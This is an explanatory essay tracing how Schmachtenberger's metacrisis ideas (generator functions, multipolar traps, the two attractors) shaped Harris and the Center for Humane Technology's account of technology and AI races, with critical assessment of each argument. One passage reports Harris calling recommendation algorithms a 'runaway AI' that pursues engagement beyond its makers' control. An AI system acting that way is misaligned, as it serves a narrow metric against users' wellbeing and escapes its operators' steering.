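# Tristan Harris, Daniel Schmachtenberger and the metacrisis: how the Center for Humane Technology came to explain AI races

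## Who are Harris and Schmachtenberger, and what did they share before 2021?

Tristan Harris is an American technology ethicist who became known for criticising social media and now campaigns on artificial intelligence. In 2018 he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology (the Center), a US nonprofit that works through podcasts, courses and testimony to lawmakers. Daniel Schmachtenberger is a social philosopher who argues that dangers as different as ecological collapse, war and badly controlled technology share a few causes. He calls these dangers and their causes, taken together, the metacrisis. The two men are friends, and Harris has publicly credited Schmachtenberger since 2018.

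The Center turned to AI in 2023 and explained the danger largely as a race among companies and states. That explanation is similar enough to Schmachtenberger's work to raise the question of how much of it came from him. Any answer has to account for Harris's earlier work on smartphones, in which he was already describing a destructive race.

### Harris and the race for attention

Harris performed magic as a child, and he likes to point out that a magician doesn't need to be cleverer than the audience, only to know its weaknesses. At Stanford he studied in the Persuasive Technology Lab, where B. J. Fogg taught students how software could change attitudes and habits. One of Harris's project partners there went on to co-found Instagram. Google bought Harris's start-up, Apture, in 2011. As a design ethicist at Google, he worked on how a company should use its influence over what billions of people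 think about.

In 2013 Harris sent some colleagues at Google a 141-slide presentation asking them to respect users' attention. Tens of thousands of Google employees eventually saw it. In *Optimizing for Engagement*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Harris (2019) says he still failed to change Google from inside because companies lack the incentive to change. He left in December 2015 to promote Time Well Spent, a movement that asked designers to help people live the lives they want instead of maximising their screen time.

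Mark Zuckerberg adopted the slogan for Facebook in January 2018. That March, Nusca (2018), in *It's Time for Tech Companies to Build More Humane Products*, introduced Harris as a man the industry already knew for his years at Google. Harris founded the Center the same year with Randima Fernando and Aza Raskin, the designer who invented infinite scroll. The Center launched a podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, in 2019. In 2020 its founders appeared in the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, which 38 million households watched in its first month.

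All this rested on one argument about competition, which Harris set out most fully for the senators in 2019. Social networks are free to users and earn more from advertisers the longer users stay. Because people have limited attention, the platforms compete for the same hours, and each must use stronger techniques than its rivals used last time. Harris calls this the "race to the bottom of the brain stem" because each round targets a less deliberate part of the mind.

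He described the rounds in order. Designers first borrowed from slot machines by giving people an unpredictable reward each time they pulled down a feed to refresh it. Infinite scroll removed the point at which a person might naturally put the phone away. Follower counts and likes then got people hooked on attention from one another. Photo apps added filters that flatter the face, and Harris cited a 2018 survey in which 55% of plastic surgeons had seen patients who mainly wanted to look better in selfies, up from 13% two years earlier. Companies then competed through algorithms. YouTube's software uses past clicks to build a model of each viewer, which Harris calls a voodoo doll, and tests videos on it to predict which one will keep the person watching. Recommendations drove 70% of the site's traffic by the time he testified. When attention began to run out, companies split it by getting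 each person to follow three or four streams at once.

No single firm can easily opt out of this competition. Harris said in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, released on 27 January 2020 (*Transcript of Episode 38*), that once one company introduces infinite scroll or autoplaying video, the others have to follow.

This account of incentives is hard to fault, but the damage is harder to establish. Harris told the senators that severe depressive symptoms among teenage girls rose 170% between 2010 and 2017, and he blamed the constant visibility that social apps impose. The timing fits his explanation, but timing alone cannot show that the apps caused the rise, or how much of it they caused.

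### Schmachtenberger and the Consilience Project

Schmachtenberger came from further outside the technology industry. According to the biography in *Overcoming existential risks by redesigning civilization*, he was home-schooled and introduced early to Buckminster Fuller's design science, permaculture and the study of complex systems. He co-founded the Neurohacker Collective, where he directed research on personalised medicine and "human optimization" and hosted a podcast. Head First with Dr. Hill (2017) introduced him as the founder of two further ventures, the Emergence Project and the Critical Path Institute. Helena's *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, a later profile, listed interests that included catastrophic risk, the decay of institutions and the collapse of civilisations.

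Schmachtenberger's views are hard to check because most of them exist as hours of recorded talk. His main written outlet is the Consilience Project, an online publication whose articles carry no individual bylines. In *About the Project*, the team explains that anonymity keeps readers on the content and lets writers speak without fear of retribution. The page lists Schmachtenberger under "Project Strategy", alongside the education theorist Zak Stein and a dozen or so others. The parent body, the Civilization Research Institute, takes responsibility for every article as an organisation and also publishes longer work under its own name, such as *Reality Check* (2025).

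The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 030* presented the project as newly launched on 22 April 2021. In that episode, Schmachtenberger said that he and his colleagues had chosen to write a web of linked articles instead of one big book, so that readers could start anywhere. This format leaves no single text in which he commits himself to the whole argument, and it makes it hard to tell which sentences are his. The transcripts of Rutt's show are rough and unrevised, and one of them gives Schmachtenberger's surname as "Stockton Berger".

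The project's founding concern is sense-making, the ability of people and societies to work out what is true and what matters before they act. The Consilience team holds that this ability is declining just as technology raises the stakes of every decision.

### The conversation of 2018

Schmachtenberger had put that same thought to Harris three years earlier, in a 2018 episode of *Collective Insights*, the Neurohacker Collective's podcast. The full episode survives as Civilization Emerging's *How Social Media and Ai Hijack Your Brain*. In it, Schmachtenberger mentions Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy whose harvesting of Facebook data became a scandal in March 2018. The podcast's episode list, which runs from newest to oldest, places the interview seven episodes before one dated 11 October (Collective Insights, 2018). Harris and Schmachtenberger were already friends by then, and Schmachtenberger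 told listeners that they had been in these conversations "for a couple years now".

At first, Harris explained his views and Schmachtenberger asked him questions. Harris laid out the advertising model and the race, then answered what he called the number one objection, that people have always worried about new media. He gave four reasons why the smartphone differs from television. People carry it everywhere and check it 150 times a day. It shows them what their friends are doing and whether their friends approve of them. Powerful computers choose what comes next. Every user gets a different selection.

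Schmachtenberger then argued Facebook's side. He asked why the company shouldn't give people cat videos if they click on them, and what right Harris had to act as their parent. Harris compared Facebook to someone who puts a box of doughnuts in front of a man each time he says he wants to go to the gym, watches him eat them, and concludes that he never wanted to go. He said Facebook had reasoned this way for a decade. Somebody always arranges the options people choose from, so the company could not claim to be standing back. This reply refutes the idea that platforms are neutral, but it doesn't settle who should decide what a good set of options is, which was the harder half of the objection.

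Some researchers worried that a future AI would pursue a simple goal beyond anyone's control. Harris told them that Facebook's news feed already "is a runaway AI", and that YouTube's recommendations are too. In his view, both pursue a simple goal, time on site, and their makers cannot fully steer them. He was still making this argument in November 2025, when he called social media humanity's first contact with "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue" in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post.

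Harris acknowledged the debt when Schmachtenberger asked what all this did to people's ability to make sense of the world. He replied that sense-making "becomes totally fractured", and added, "I learned a lot of this speaking with you, Daniel". He thought the worst harm, ahead of addiction and lost time, was that people now lived in separate realities while believing they shared one, and he called this the most important aspect of the whole system. So Harris owed Schmachtenberger more than a word. His concern had moved from the person who wasted an evening, as in Time Well Spent, to a society that could no longer agree on facts.

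Schmachtenberger went further. He said technology extends the reach of human choices while damaging the understanding that informs them, and he asked what happens when sense-making goes down as choice-making goes up. He also offered a reason why feeds would affect people so deeply. A horse walks within minutes of birth, he said, while a human takes a year, because humans build their own surroundings and must be born able to adapt to any of them. Those surroundings therefore shape what people believe and how they act, and for many people they are now digital.

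At this stage, the two men supported this picture only with anecdotes. They pointed to Democrats who could not imagine Trump winning, and to activists astonished by how the Standing Rock pipeline protest looked on a Midwesterner's feed. These examples show that people misjudge their opponents, but not that feeds had broken up a reality people once shared. Showing that would require a comparison with how well earlier generations understood each other, which neither man offered.

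Judging by the conversation, Harris contributed the attention race, the persuasion techniques, the critique of Facebook's view of choice and the runaway AI. He credited Schmachtenberger with much of his thinking on fractured sense-making. Their contributions are still a little hard to separate, because they had been talking for two years by then. When Harris described attention as a finite resource, he remarked that this touched on "resource dynamics" Schmachtenberger knew well.

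### What Harris had taken up by 2021

Over the next two years the overlap grew. In his 2019 testimony Harris warned that platforms were "destroying our sensemaking at a time we need it the most". He told senators that distraction, polarisation, loneliness and conspiracy thinking were one interconnected system of harms, which the Center had named "human downgrading", and that people who had lost the capacity for nuance could not solve the world's urgent problems. His argument resembles the metacrisis argument on a smaller scale, since both trace many problems to one underlying cause. Harris did not attribute it to Schmachtenberger. In the written testimony he thanked Yael Eisenstat and Roger McNamee for contributions and borrowed a comparison with climate change from the pollster Frank Luntz.

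Harris named Schmachtenberger repeatedly on Rutt's show in January 2020. He took "the Daniel Schmachtenberger view" (the transcript garbles the name) on the need to restart sense-making. He repeated Schmachtenberger's maxim, adapted from the futurist Barbara Marx Hubbard, that people with the power of gods need the wisdom of gods. He also cited Schmachtenberger's claim that fast-improving technology produces too many kinds of harm to clean up afterwards, so society must deal with them at the source.

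Harris used two more terms without crediting a source. They were "generator functions", Schmachtenberger's expression for underlying causes that keep producing new catastrophic risks, and "multipolar traps", situations in which each competitor gains by doing something that leaves them all worse off when they all do it. Both are among the topics of Globehackers' *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, a podcast interview with him. Harris used "generator functions" more narrowly than Schmachtenberger does, applying it to the advertising business model and the lack of any way to verify identity online as causes of problems on social media.

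The second term fits only part of his material. He applied it to the press, where it fits well. A science magazine that refuses to exaggerate loses readers to one that does, and when they all exaggerate, none has gained and the public trusts none of them. The term fits the platforms less well. Facebook was worth some $500 billion in 2018, by Harris's own figure, so the race had not ruined the companies, and most of the harm fell on users and public life. The difference matters for remedies, because companies have reason to welcome a rule that binds them all if they are hurting each other, but to fight it if they are profiting at other people's expense.

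Harris and Schmachtenberger still differed on remedies. Rutt told Harris that he, Schmachtenberger and others were working on "Game B", a fundamental redesign of society, and doubted that anything less would be enough. Harris agreed that the problem was enormous, but thought that fixing technology might take about a thousand people, most of them executives, designers and regulators in a single country. Yet he also said that climate change worried him more than social media did, and that he worked on social media because polarised societies could never agree on what to do about the climate.

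He carried that view back to the Senate on 27 April 2021, five days after Rutt released his conversation with Schmachtenberger about the Consilience Project. Representatives of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube sat on the same panel. In his written statement, Harris told the senators to ask what would make up a "humane" digital infrastructure for Western democracies, one that strengthened their ability to meet the threats they faced, rather than judge the companies by their content policies or numbers of moderators. In a follow-up discussion, listed in the Center for Humane Technology's *All episodes*, he framed the issue as whether the platforms' business model was "a good way to organize society".

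The testimony judged platforms by how they affect a society's ability to handle its other problems. That approach is central to Schmachtenberger's thinking, so in that sense the testimony already drew on metacrisis ideas, though it did not make the full claim that those other problems share their causes. Not every similarity is evidence of borrowing. The testimony's concern for Western democracies resembles what Schmachtenberger had just told Rutt's listeners, that open societies need better-informed citizens than closed ones do. But Harris had already warned senators in 2019 that America would fall behind China if it alone degraded its citizens' judgement.

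The Center for Humane Technology released the discussion of the hearing as episode 35 of its podcast. Schmachtenberger was the guest on episode 36, which was about whether addiction, disinformation, polarisation and climate change are all symptoms of one metacrisis.

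## What is the metacrisis, and does the argument for it hold?

The Center for Humane Technology released the episode *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* on 25 June 2021. In the episode notes, its staff described Schmachtenberger as Harris's "friend and mentor" and were open about planning to borrow his ideas, promising "key frames we look forward to using in future episodes". They also released the unedited conversation and recommended hearing both versions. *What's Really Driving Global Problems in the World Today?*, on Schmachtenberger's site Civilization Emerging, repeats that advice.

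Schmachtenberger argued that because the symptoms of the metacrisis share causes, treating them one at a time can make matters worse. If a campaign against elephant poaching ignores hunger, poachers may turn to an even rarer animal. Fact-checkers trying to reduce misinformation may deepen polarisation.

Both examples are plausible, but they show only that narrow fixes have side effects, not, as he concludes, that hunger, poaching and misinformation share a cause.

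The idea of a problem underlying other problems was not new either, and Schmachtenberger's contribution was a short list of causes. In *Why are we not talking more about the metacrisis perspective*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant quoted a writer who traces the idea to a 1970 Club of Rome report, which described 49 "continuous critical problems", also called "meta-problems".

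### The three generator functions

The Center's notes list three generator functions: rivalrous dynamics, "the subsuming of our substrate" and exponential technology.

Schmachtenberger uses "rivalry" to mean any contest, such as an arms race or overfishing, in which a person, company or country can get ahead at the expense of outsiders or of something everyone shares. In an interview published as The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, he blamed incentives. If nobody makes money from wild birds but somebody could make money from a farm on their habitat, somebody will build the farm. Lawmakers can forbid it, but the people who profit from the harm can use their profits to influence the law.

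Rivalry is as old as life, so he also had to explain why it would be fatal now. He compares tools with evolution, an argument he credits partly to a colleague, Forrest Landry. When a mutation makes lions a little faster, they catch the slowest gazelles and the survivors breed a faster herd, so neither species pulls far ahead. Humans can invent a better weapon far sooner than their prey can adapt to it, and rivals then copy the weapon and improve it. Schmachtenberger suggested that a president's power to kill might be billions or trillions of times an ordinary citizen's. That can't be literally true with about eight billion people on Earth, but the difference is still far greater than between any two lions.

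The substrate is whatever a society depends on and can't easily rebuild. In Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, Schmachtenberger contrasts complex systems, such as the biosphere, which organise and repair themselves, with the complicated things people build, which do neither. As the built world grows, it depletes resources in some places and piles up waste in others, and the whole becomes more fragile. He told Rutt that efficiency doesn't solve the problem. When people get 20% more out of each unit of energy, new uses for it become profitable, and they may end up burning more than before, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

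The Center's notes connect Harris's attention race to the theory by placing the degradation of attention beside that of the biosphere. The comparison is loose, because a fishery may never recover from overfishing, while someone who puts down a phone recovers their attention by the next day, unless years of use have damaged their ability to concentrate.

Schmachtenberger says these causes make the danger "overdetermined", meaning that there are several routes to disaster, so if governments prevented a particular war or AI catastrophe, another threat would soon take its place. He concludes: "Any civilization that doesn’t address these generator functions will inexorably self-terminate."

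In the episode, Schmachtenberger also said that before the Second World War a society could collapse without taking the others with it. The atomic bomb ended that, and the superpowers managed the new danger through the United Nations, the Bretton Woods economic agreements and the threat of mutual destruction. He thinks this order no longer works, because more countries have nuclear weapons, small groups can obtain other catastrophic weapons, and humanity is reaching the limits of the biosphere. In an interview with the podcast Future Thinkers, he argued that supply chains now connect the world so tightly that a collapse would be a collapse of everything. He expects societies to drift towards either chaos or oppression unless they build an alternative, which he calls a "third attractor".

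### The multipolar trap

The multipolar trap is the link between rivalry and ruin. In ServiceSpace's *Multi-polar Traps*, Schmachtenberger argues that competitors in this kind of race can destroy the whole system, including themselves. He compares them to cancer cells, which are most numerous just before they kill the patient and die too.

The blogger Scott Alexander had popularised the phrase seven years before the episode. His essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) applied it to competitions in which anyone can gain an edge by sacrificing some other value, so that eventually everyone sacrifices it. He called this process Moloch, a name taken from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. At the start of the essay, he lists Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among that month's reading. Bostrom uses "multipolar" for a future with many competing powers, so Alexander probably took the adjective from him.

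Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, counts fourteen such situations in Alexander's essay. In one, fishermen would all gain if everyone filtered their waste, but they can't punish those who don't. Alexander also saw that the obvious cure, a central authority, is dangerous. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, that such an authority could coordinate everything but might turn out to be Stalin, while people free of all authority stay "stuck in every stupid multipolar trap Moloch can devise". Schmachtenberger's choice between oppression and chaos is very close to this. He probably took the phrase from Alexander, directly or through friends, though philosophers were weighing order against liberty long before either man.

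A small example shows how the trap works. The numbers are invented and represent what one of two competing platforms gains from each choice.

| The rival chooses | Restraint | Aggression | Aggression, with a fine of 2 | Aggression, if the harm also reaches a lone aggressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Aggression | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Without a fine, aggression is always the better choice for a platform. It earns 4 instead of 3 against a restrained rival, and 1 instead of 0 against an aggressive one. Both platforms therefore choose it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* criticises Alexander for assuming that people are completely selfish, and suggests that 95% selfish is more accurate. But that much goodwill would not change the outcome here, because restraint is the better choice only if a platform values its rival's gains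 more than a third as much as its own.

A fine of 2 on aggression reverses the decision by making restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. Any fine above 1 would do the same, but only if the platforms expect to pay it. If they think they will escape a fine of 2 half the time, the expected fine is only 1, and restraint no longer has an advantage. This is why Schmachtenberger's worry about the influence of money on law matters.

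In the last column, there is no fine, but the harm also reaches a platform that is aggressive alone, perhaps because disgusted users give up social media altogether. That platform gets 2. A platform now does better by holding back if its rival does, getting 3 instead of 2, but it still does better by being aggressive if its rival is, getting 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint and mutual aggression can therefore both last. Each platform should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

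Common knowledge can help in this second situation. If both platforms see the harm coming, and each knows that the other sees it, each has reason to expect the other to hold back. In the original trap, the same confidence would be useless or worse, because a platform that was sure its rival would hold back could press ahead and take the payoff of 4. Campaigners who rely on public awareness therefore need to show that the harm also hurts those who cause it. The table also leaves out the users, who may lose no matter what the platforms choose.

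Rutt, playing what he called the cheerful skeptic, objected that democracies might be able to keep money out of politics and make companies pay for the damage they do to others. He also pointed to Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources while living among competitive economies. Schmachtenberger replied that such reforms were formally impossible, because markets and governments each have built-in features that lead to failure.

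"Impossible" is too strong, because the fine in the example gets both platforms out of the trap while leaving them as rivalrous as before. Schmachtenberger has good reason to doubt that governments will impose such fines and administer them honestly, but that is a judgement about politics, and past cases can be evidence against it. A critic replying to *The root cause*, a dialogue on the Effective Altruism Forum that makes the case for the metacrisis, cited the agreements on chemical weapons, nuclear proliferation and CFCs (the gases that damaged the ozone layer), all of which left competition between states in place. A defender could answer that CFCs were an easy case because manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and that military power has no comparable substitute.

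### Must such a civilisation destroy itself?

The claim about self-termination is partly about probability. If civilisation runs a constant 1% risk of ending each year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. At 0.1% a year, its chance of lasting a century is about 90%. Any constant risk makes ruin certain in the long run, and if the risk rises, ruin is likely to come sooner.

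Civilisation may survive indefinitely if the yearly risk of catastrophe keeps falling. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show that this is possible only if the cumulative risk, the yearly risk added up over the whole future, is finite. If that total is *X*, they put the chance of permanent survival at *e*^(−*X*).

*Survival Strategies* (2008) expresses the total of an endless series of shrinking risks as a number of years at the starting level. If an annual risk of 1% shrinks by about a hundredth of itself each year, the chance of surviving forever is about 37%, the same as the chance of surviving 100 years at a constant 1%.

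A falling risk avoids certain ruin only if it falls fast enough. If the risk were 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on, the yearly risk would approach zero, but the sum would grow without limit, so ruin would eventually be certain. Even so, civilisation would have about an 87% chance of lasting a million years. Schmachtenberger's "inexorably" covers both this case and a collapse within decades, but only a collapse within decades would justify rebuilding society now.

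Schmachtenberger therefore needs to show that yearly risk cannot fall quickly while the generator functions remain. He argued to Rutt that rivals who keep increasing their power on a finite planet must eventually do more harm than it can absorb. This assumes that harm grows with power, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe how it might not. In one of their models, new technology always adds danger, but a richer society gives up more consumption for safety because it has less need of extra goods and a more valuable future to lose. Risk can then rise before it falls. They conclude that faster growth usually improves the odds of long-term survival, and that freezing technology would leave humanity exposed to today's dangers indefinitely.

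But the model has a single planner deciding how much to spend on safety, and Schmachtenberger's complaint is that nobody holds that position. Each rival in a race bears the burden of its own caution, while the others share the benefit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can raise the risk when policy fails badly enough. They also acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism that people have mostly asserted, with little argument, that the present is a temporary period of danger. So the disagreement is largely about how badly governments perform when they compete, which neither side can settle with mathematics.

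Schmachtenberger's own account of history also counts against "must". He says the superpowers kept existential risk under control for decades after 1945 while remaining armed rivals, partly by threatening each other with destruction. He can reply that deterrence is easier between two states than among many states and small groups. That is a good reason to expect the risk to rise, but it doesn't prove that nobody can reduce it without ending rivalry.

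### Too few causes, or too many?

Schmachtenberger's list of causes keeps changing. The podcast notes give three, while his written statement gives two and treats exponential technology as a multiplier of rivalry. Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors* gives perverse incentives, broken feedback loops and short-term decision-making as further examples, and attributes "[almost] all" catastrophic risks to the same functions. These versions overlap heavily, and some redrafting doesn't discredit a theory. But if causes can be added whenever a new danger needs explaining, the theory's success in explaining dangers isn't evidence that it is correct.

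The breadth of "rivalry" causes a similar problem, because the word covers a nuclear stand-off, a fishing fleet and two apps competing for teenagers, which call for very different remedies. Schmachtenberger can fairly answer that a shared cause is worth knowing even when the remedies differ, just as it is worth knowing that smoking causes several diseases that need different treatments. But doctors have been able to compare smokers with non-smokers, while no one has technological civilisations without rivalry to compare with ours.

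He sometimes points to a second thinker who reached a similar view. In a 2022 interview for The Great Simplification, he said he and his host had been looking at the same thing, which the host called a "super organism" and he called generator functions. He added that their approaches had by then influenced each other, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent findings would be.

The other evidence is historical. Schmachtenberger told Rutt that most earlier civilisations decayed from within, and the character who argues for the metacrisis in *The root cause* says that every civilisation so far has destroyed itself, naming the Babylonians, Romans, Mongols and Ottomans. A reader objected that these were mostly states and dynasties, and that some fell to outside pressure or gave way to local competitors while their people carried on. *Navigating polycrisis*, a study of how past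 societies responded to a changing climate, criticises scholars of collapse for returning to a few famous cases and rarely learning anything that applies more widely. It adds that a so-called collapse can itself be a way of adapting. Schmachtenberger also weakens the historical argument when he says that exponential technology makes the present different in kind, because the more different it is, the less we can learn about it from Rome.

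Parts of the theory can be tested. Economists can measure whether efficiency leads people to use more energy, and political scientists can study how often industries weaken the rules that bind them. The claim that civilisation will end unless it changes cannot be tested in the same way, because it gives no date and is therefore consistent with any number of years of survival.

"Polycrisis" is often used as a synonym for "metacrisis", but researchers who study the polycrisis make a different and more modest claim. In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) study how crises become entangled, whether or not they share a root. They describe a crisis as the result of slow stresses combined with a fast trigger, and identify three ways crises in different systems can connect: several systems may suffer the same stress, one crisis may set off another, or two may feed each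 other. Only the common stress resembles a generator function, while hunger that drives poaching is closer to one crisis setting off another.

This approach gives researchers individual links to check, though this work is at an early stage. *Monitoring Canada's Health Care Polycrisis Through News Headline Analysis* tested whether news coverage of one problem predicts coverage of another, and found that more stories about food insecurity generally preceded more stories about housing by a month. The hardships themselves may be connected differently from the news coverage.

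### Why effective altruists mostly stayed away

The person who started the discussion of the metacrisis on the effective altruists' forum had found almost nothing there about Schmachtenberger's work. His subject should have suited effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, because many of them worry about human extinction.

Some reasons were practical. Participants asked for a solid written introduction and complained that most of the material was on video. One wanted clear pairs of problem and solution, with good evidence and a way to tell whether the solution was working. He thought approval voting, in which voters may support as many candidates as they like, met this standard, and was less excited by proposals to question what money means. He also noticed that his community already knew much of the theory under the name Moloch. Another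 participant, who had written about Game B, was 75% confident that civilisations like the present one are not inherently self-terminating.

A defender answered that specific, measurable projects can do nothing about the larger danger. This would be persuasive if he could say which projects would address that danger. He suggested ways of building trust at scale, since lack of trust holds up work on almost every other problem. People could at least try these.

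*The root cause* addresses the same resistance by scoring the metacrisis on the three tests that effective altruists use to compare problems. Its advocate gives it 10 out of 10 for scale and 9 for neglect, but only 2 for tractability, the chance that extra effort will help. The sceptic in the dialogue, who works on AI safety, says that transformative AI is a few years away and that a patient having a heart attack needs a defibrillator, not a low-fat diet. The advocate replies that AI may take longer than the sceptic expects, that culture can change quickly, and that technology can speed the change. One critic pointed out that the meaning of "culture" had shifted during the argument, since memes change in weeks but the advocate had blamed assumptions that go back to the Enlightenment.

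Readers also objected that a single remedy for five problems is less likely to exist than five separate remedies, and that talk of one metacrisis can make all threats seem equally serious when some may be far more urgent. Both objections weaken the case for working on shared causes first, though neither refutes the idea that such causes exist.

The two communities have since begun to mix. *What is integral altruism?* introduces a group that wants to combine effective altruism with ideas from metacrisis circles and elsewhere. A commenter on the group's announcement granted that metacrisis thinkers had produced "real analytical tools", but wrote that "the endpoint actions remain sparse".

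## What did the two men tell Joe Rogan's audience, and how did the Center use it?

The Center began teaching Schmachtenberger's ideas to its own followers two weeks after it released his episode. It invited listeners to a "Podcast Club" on 9 July 2021, as Global Player's *A Problem Well-Stated is Half-Solved* records. Schmachtenberger and Harris talked there with Stephanie Lepp, the podcast's executive producer. Civilization Emerging's *YUA Podcast Club* describes the format as live questions followed by optional small-group discussions.

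Late that year the two men reached a far larger audience on *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a podcast with millions of listeners. Civilization Emerging's *Tristan Harris & Daniel Schmachtenberger* lists the conversation as episode 1736. They discussed Chinese rules that were about two months old and the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had made public that autumn.

### Godlike technology and weakened judgement

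Shortly after the conversation, the Center for Humane Technology wrote *A Deeper Dive into the Meta Crisis*, which restated the worry Schmachtenberger had raised with Harris in 2018, that technology weakens people's judgement while giving them "god-like powers".

Schmachtenberger explained the adjective soon afterwards on ZDoggMD, a show hosted by a doctor. He said stone tools could never have destroyed the world, but people can now rewrite genes with CRISPR, wipe out whole species and build machines that calculate in ways no brain can.

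He also gave a biological reason why people handle this power badly. Hunter-gatherers who craved sugar, fat and salt were more likely to survive a famine. Fast-food companies now sell these ingredients without the nutrients that used to come with them, and he thinks Facebook similarly supplies approval without friendship. The host recalled hearing on Rogan's show about Palaeolithic minds with godlike technology. The biologist E. O. Wilson had drawn that contrast before either guest did, saying that humanity has Palaeolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology. The comparison with food makes the appeal of likes easy to understand, but nobody can measure what likes do to people as well as doctors can measure weight.

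On politics, Harris had better evidence than the anecdotes he and Schmachtenberger had exchanged in 2018. Haugen's documents covered a change Facebook made that year to how it ranked posts. Political parties in Poland, Hungary, Taiwan and India complained to the company after the change, Harris said in a passage transcribed in OGJRE's *What China's Crackdown on Algorithm's Means for the US*. The parties said they used to get a response when they published a paper on farm policy, but now got one only when they attacked their opponents, which they didn't want to do.

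Harris concluded that the ranking system produces more divided politicians, who then fail to deal with crises. The complaint supports the first part, since the parties said they had tested what drew attention. It doesn't show that voters elected harsher candidates as a result. A party that runs a nasty campaign also has a motive to blame Facebook for it.

### China's rules and Apple's power

Harris said it was as if Xi Jinping had seen *The Social Dilemma*. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, now showed children under 14 science experiments, museum exhibits and patriotic videos. The app limited them to 40 minutes a day, interrupted their scrolling with a five-second pause, and closed from ten at night until six in the morning.

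The closing hours address what Harris called a multipolar trap. A teenager who logs off at one in the morning while her friends are still commenting risks being left out, so they all stay up. If the app closes for everyone at once, nobody misses anything by logging off. He pointed out that this works only for people in the same time zone, which makes it easier in China, where the whole country officially uses one.

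Rogan had said he was terrified that America would have to become like China, and that vaccine passports were a step towards a social credit score. Harris shared some of the worry. He said he was describing China's model, not praising it, and that Americans should find a solution with more civil liberties. The transcript doesn't label its speakers, but it was apparently Rogan who answered, "Well I'll praise it", within a few minutes of saying he was terrified.

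Harris said little about why China's government might want such control. In an episode of the Center's podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, from around the same time, Rui Ma and Duncan Clark discussed the idea that Beijing regards its own technology companies as its biggest rival. On that view, the rules also served to bring those companies under control. This explains the patriotic videos at least as well as concern for children does.

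Harris and Schmachtenberger also argued that social media harms democracies more than authoritarian states. Harris said that Chinese soldiers carry locked-down phones, while Russia and China enter American veterans' groups on Facebook and try to radicalise the members. The US would shoot down a hostile plane, but Facebook lets a hostile propagandist target Americans by zip code. An open society that leaves its social networks alone may therefore lose ground to a closed one, so its leaders have a reason to copy the controls Rogan feared.

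One possible remedy relied on Apple rather than a government. The Center's list of topics from the episode includes how the company is "in a unique position to support humane technology". Apple earns most of its money from devices, not advertising, and it decides what apps on an iPhone may do. In April 2021 it began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Facebook's owner later estimated this would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Such a rule applies to every competitor at once, as a fine would. But a company that could close every app at ten at night would itself be an unelected central authority.

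### Why the cure for chaos can be oppression

Schmachtenberger thinks this dilemma will get worse, and his history of the post-war order explains why. Deterrence worked after 1945 because few states had the bomb, each could usually tell who would be attacking it, and each feared retaliation. Building a bomb also took rare materials and large plants that were hard to hide. Someone who engineers a virus needs much less, and may leave no sign of who did it. He said on The Great Simplification (2022) that new technology adds destructive power every year, through both accidental side effects and deliberate use in conflict.

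The Civilization Research Institute is harsher about the Cold War order, arguing that its arms agreements merely moved the competition from the number of nuclear warheads to the missiles that deliver them. That is too dismissive, because although missiles did improve, the world's stock of warheads has fallen by about 80% since the 1980s, and no state has used one in war since 1945.

An example with invented numbers shows how the risk grows when dangerous power spreads. Suppose nine states can each destroy civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in any year. The total risk is about 0.9% a year. Now suppose a million people have the same power, and each is a thousand times less likely than a state to use it. The risk is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63% a year. To get it back down to 0.9%, the police would have to stop about 99 of every 100 attacks. They can't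 know in advance who the attackers will be, so they have a reason to watch everyone.

In Schmachtenberger's account, this is how catastrophe, the first attractor, leads to dystopia, the second. In *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, the writer Benjamin Life sums up this half of the problem as "Flee the chaos and you build the cage". The other half is that dismantling the dystopia brings back the catastrophe.

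The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described much the same dilemma in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or a mix of good and harm, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear explosion from common materials. Cities could not survive long, because someone would always want to destroy one.

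Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop their citizens from committing crimes, nobody can reliably stop states from harming each other, and people have very different motives. He also covers races, including a case in which many actors each gain by doing something that slightly harms everyone.

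The two men differ most over the remedy. Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives could be enough, since a few attackers would remain. He concludes that protecting the world against every kind of black ball would require far stronger policing and global governance. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, though he is well aware of how badly a government could misuse it. Schmachtenberger would see that device as a sign that society had fallen into the second attractor. Harris seems to know both arguments. StationLM's *AI Expert Warns*, an online summary of an interview he gave in 2026, lists both Bostrom's hypothesis and Schmachtenberger's influence.

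### The Center's bowling lane

In *A Deeper Dive*, the Center compared the two attractors to the gutters of a bowling lane. Society wants to send the ball down the middle, towards a future in which technology makes people better off. One gutter is "Centralized Dystopia", where governments or other powerful groups use technology to control everyone else. The other is "Decentralized Chaos and Catastrophe", where people become more addicted, polarised and confused while they hold technology that works as a weapon. The Center thought both gutters already existed and were growing wider.

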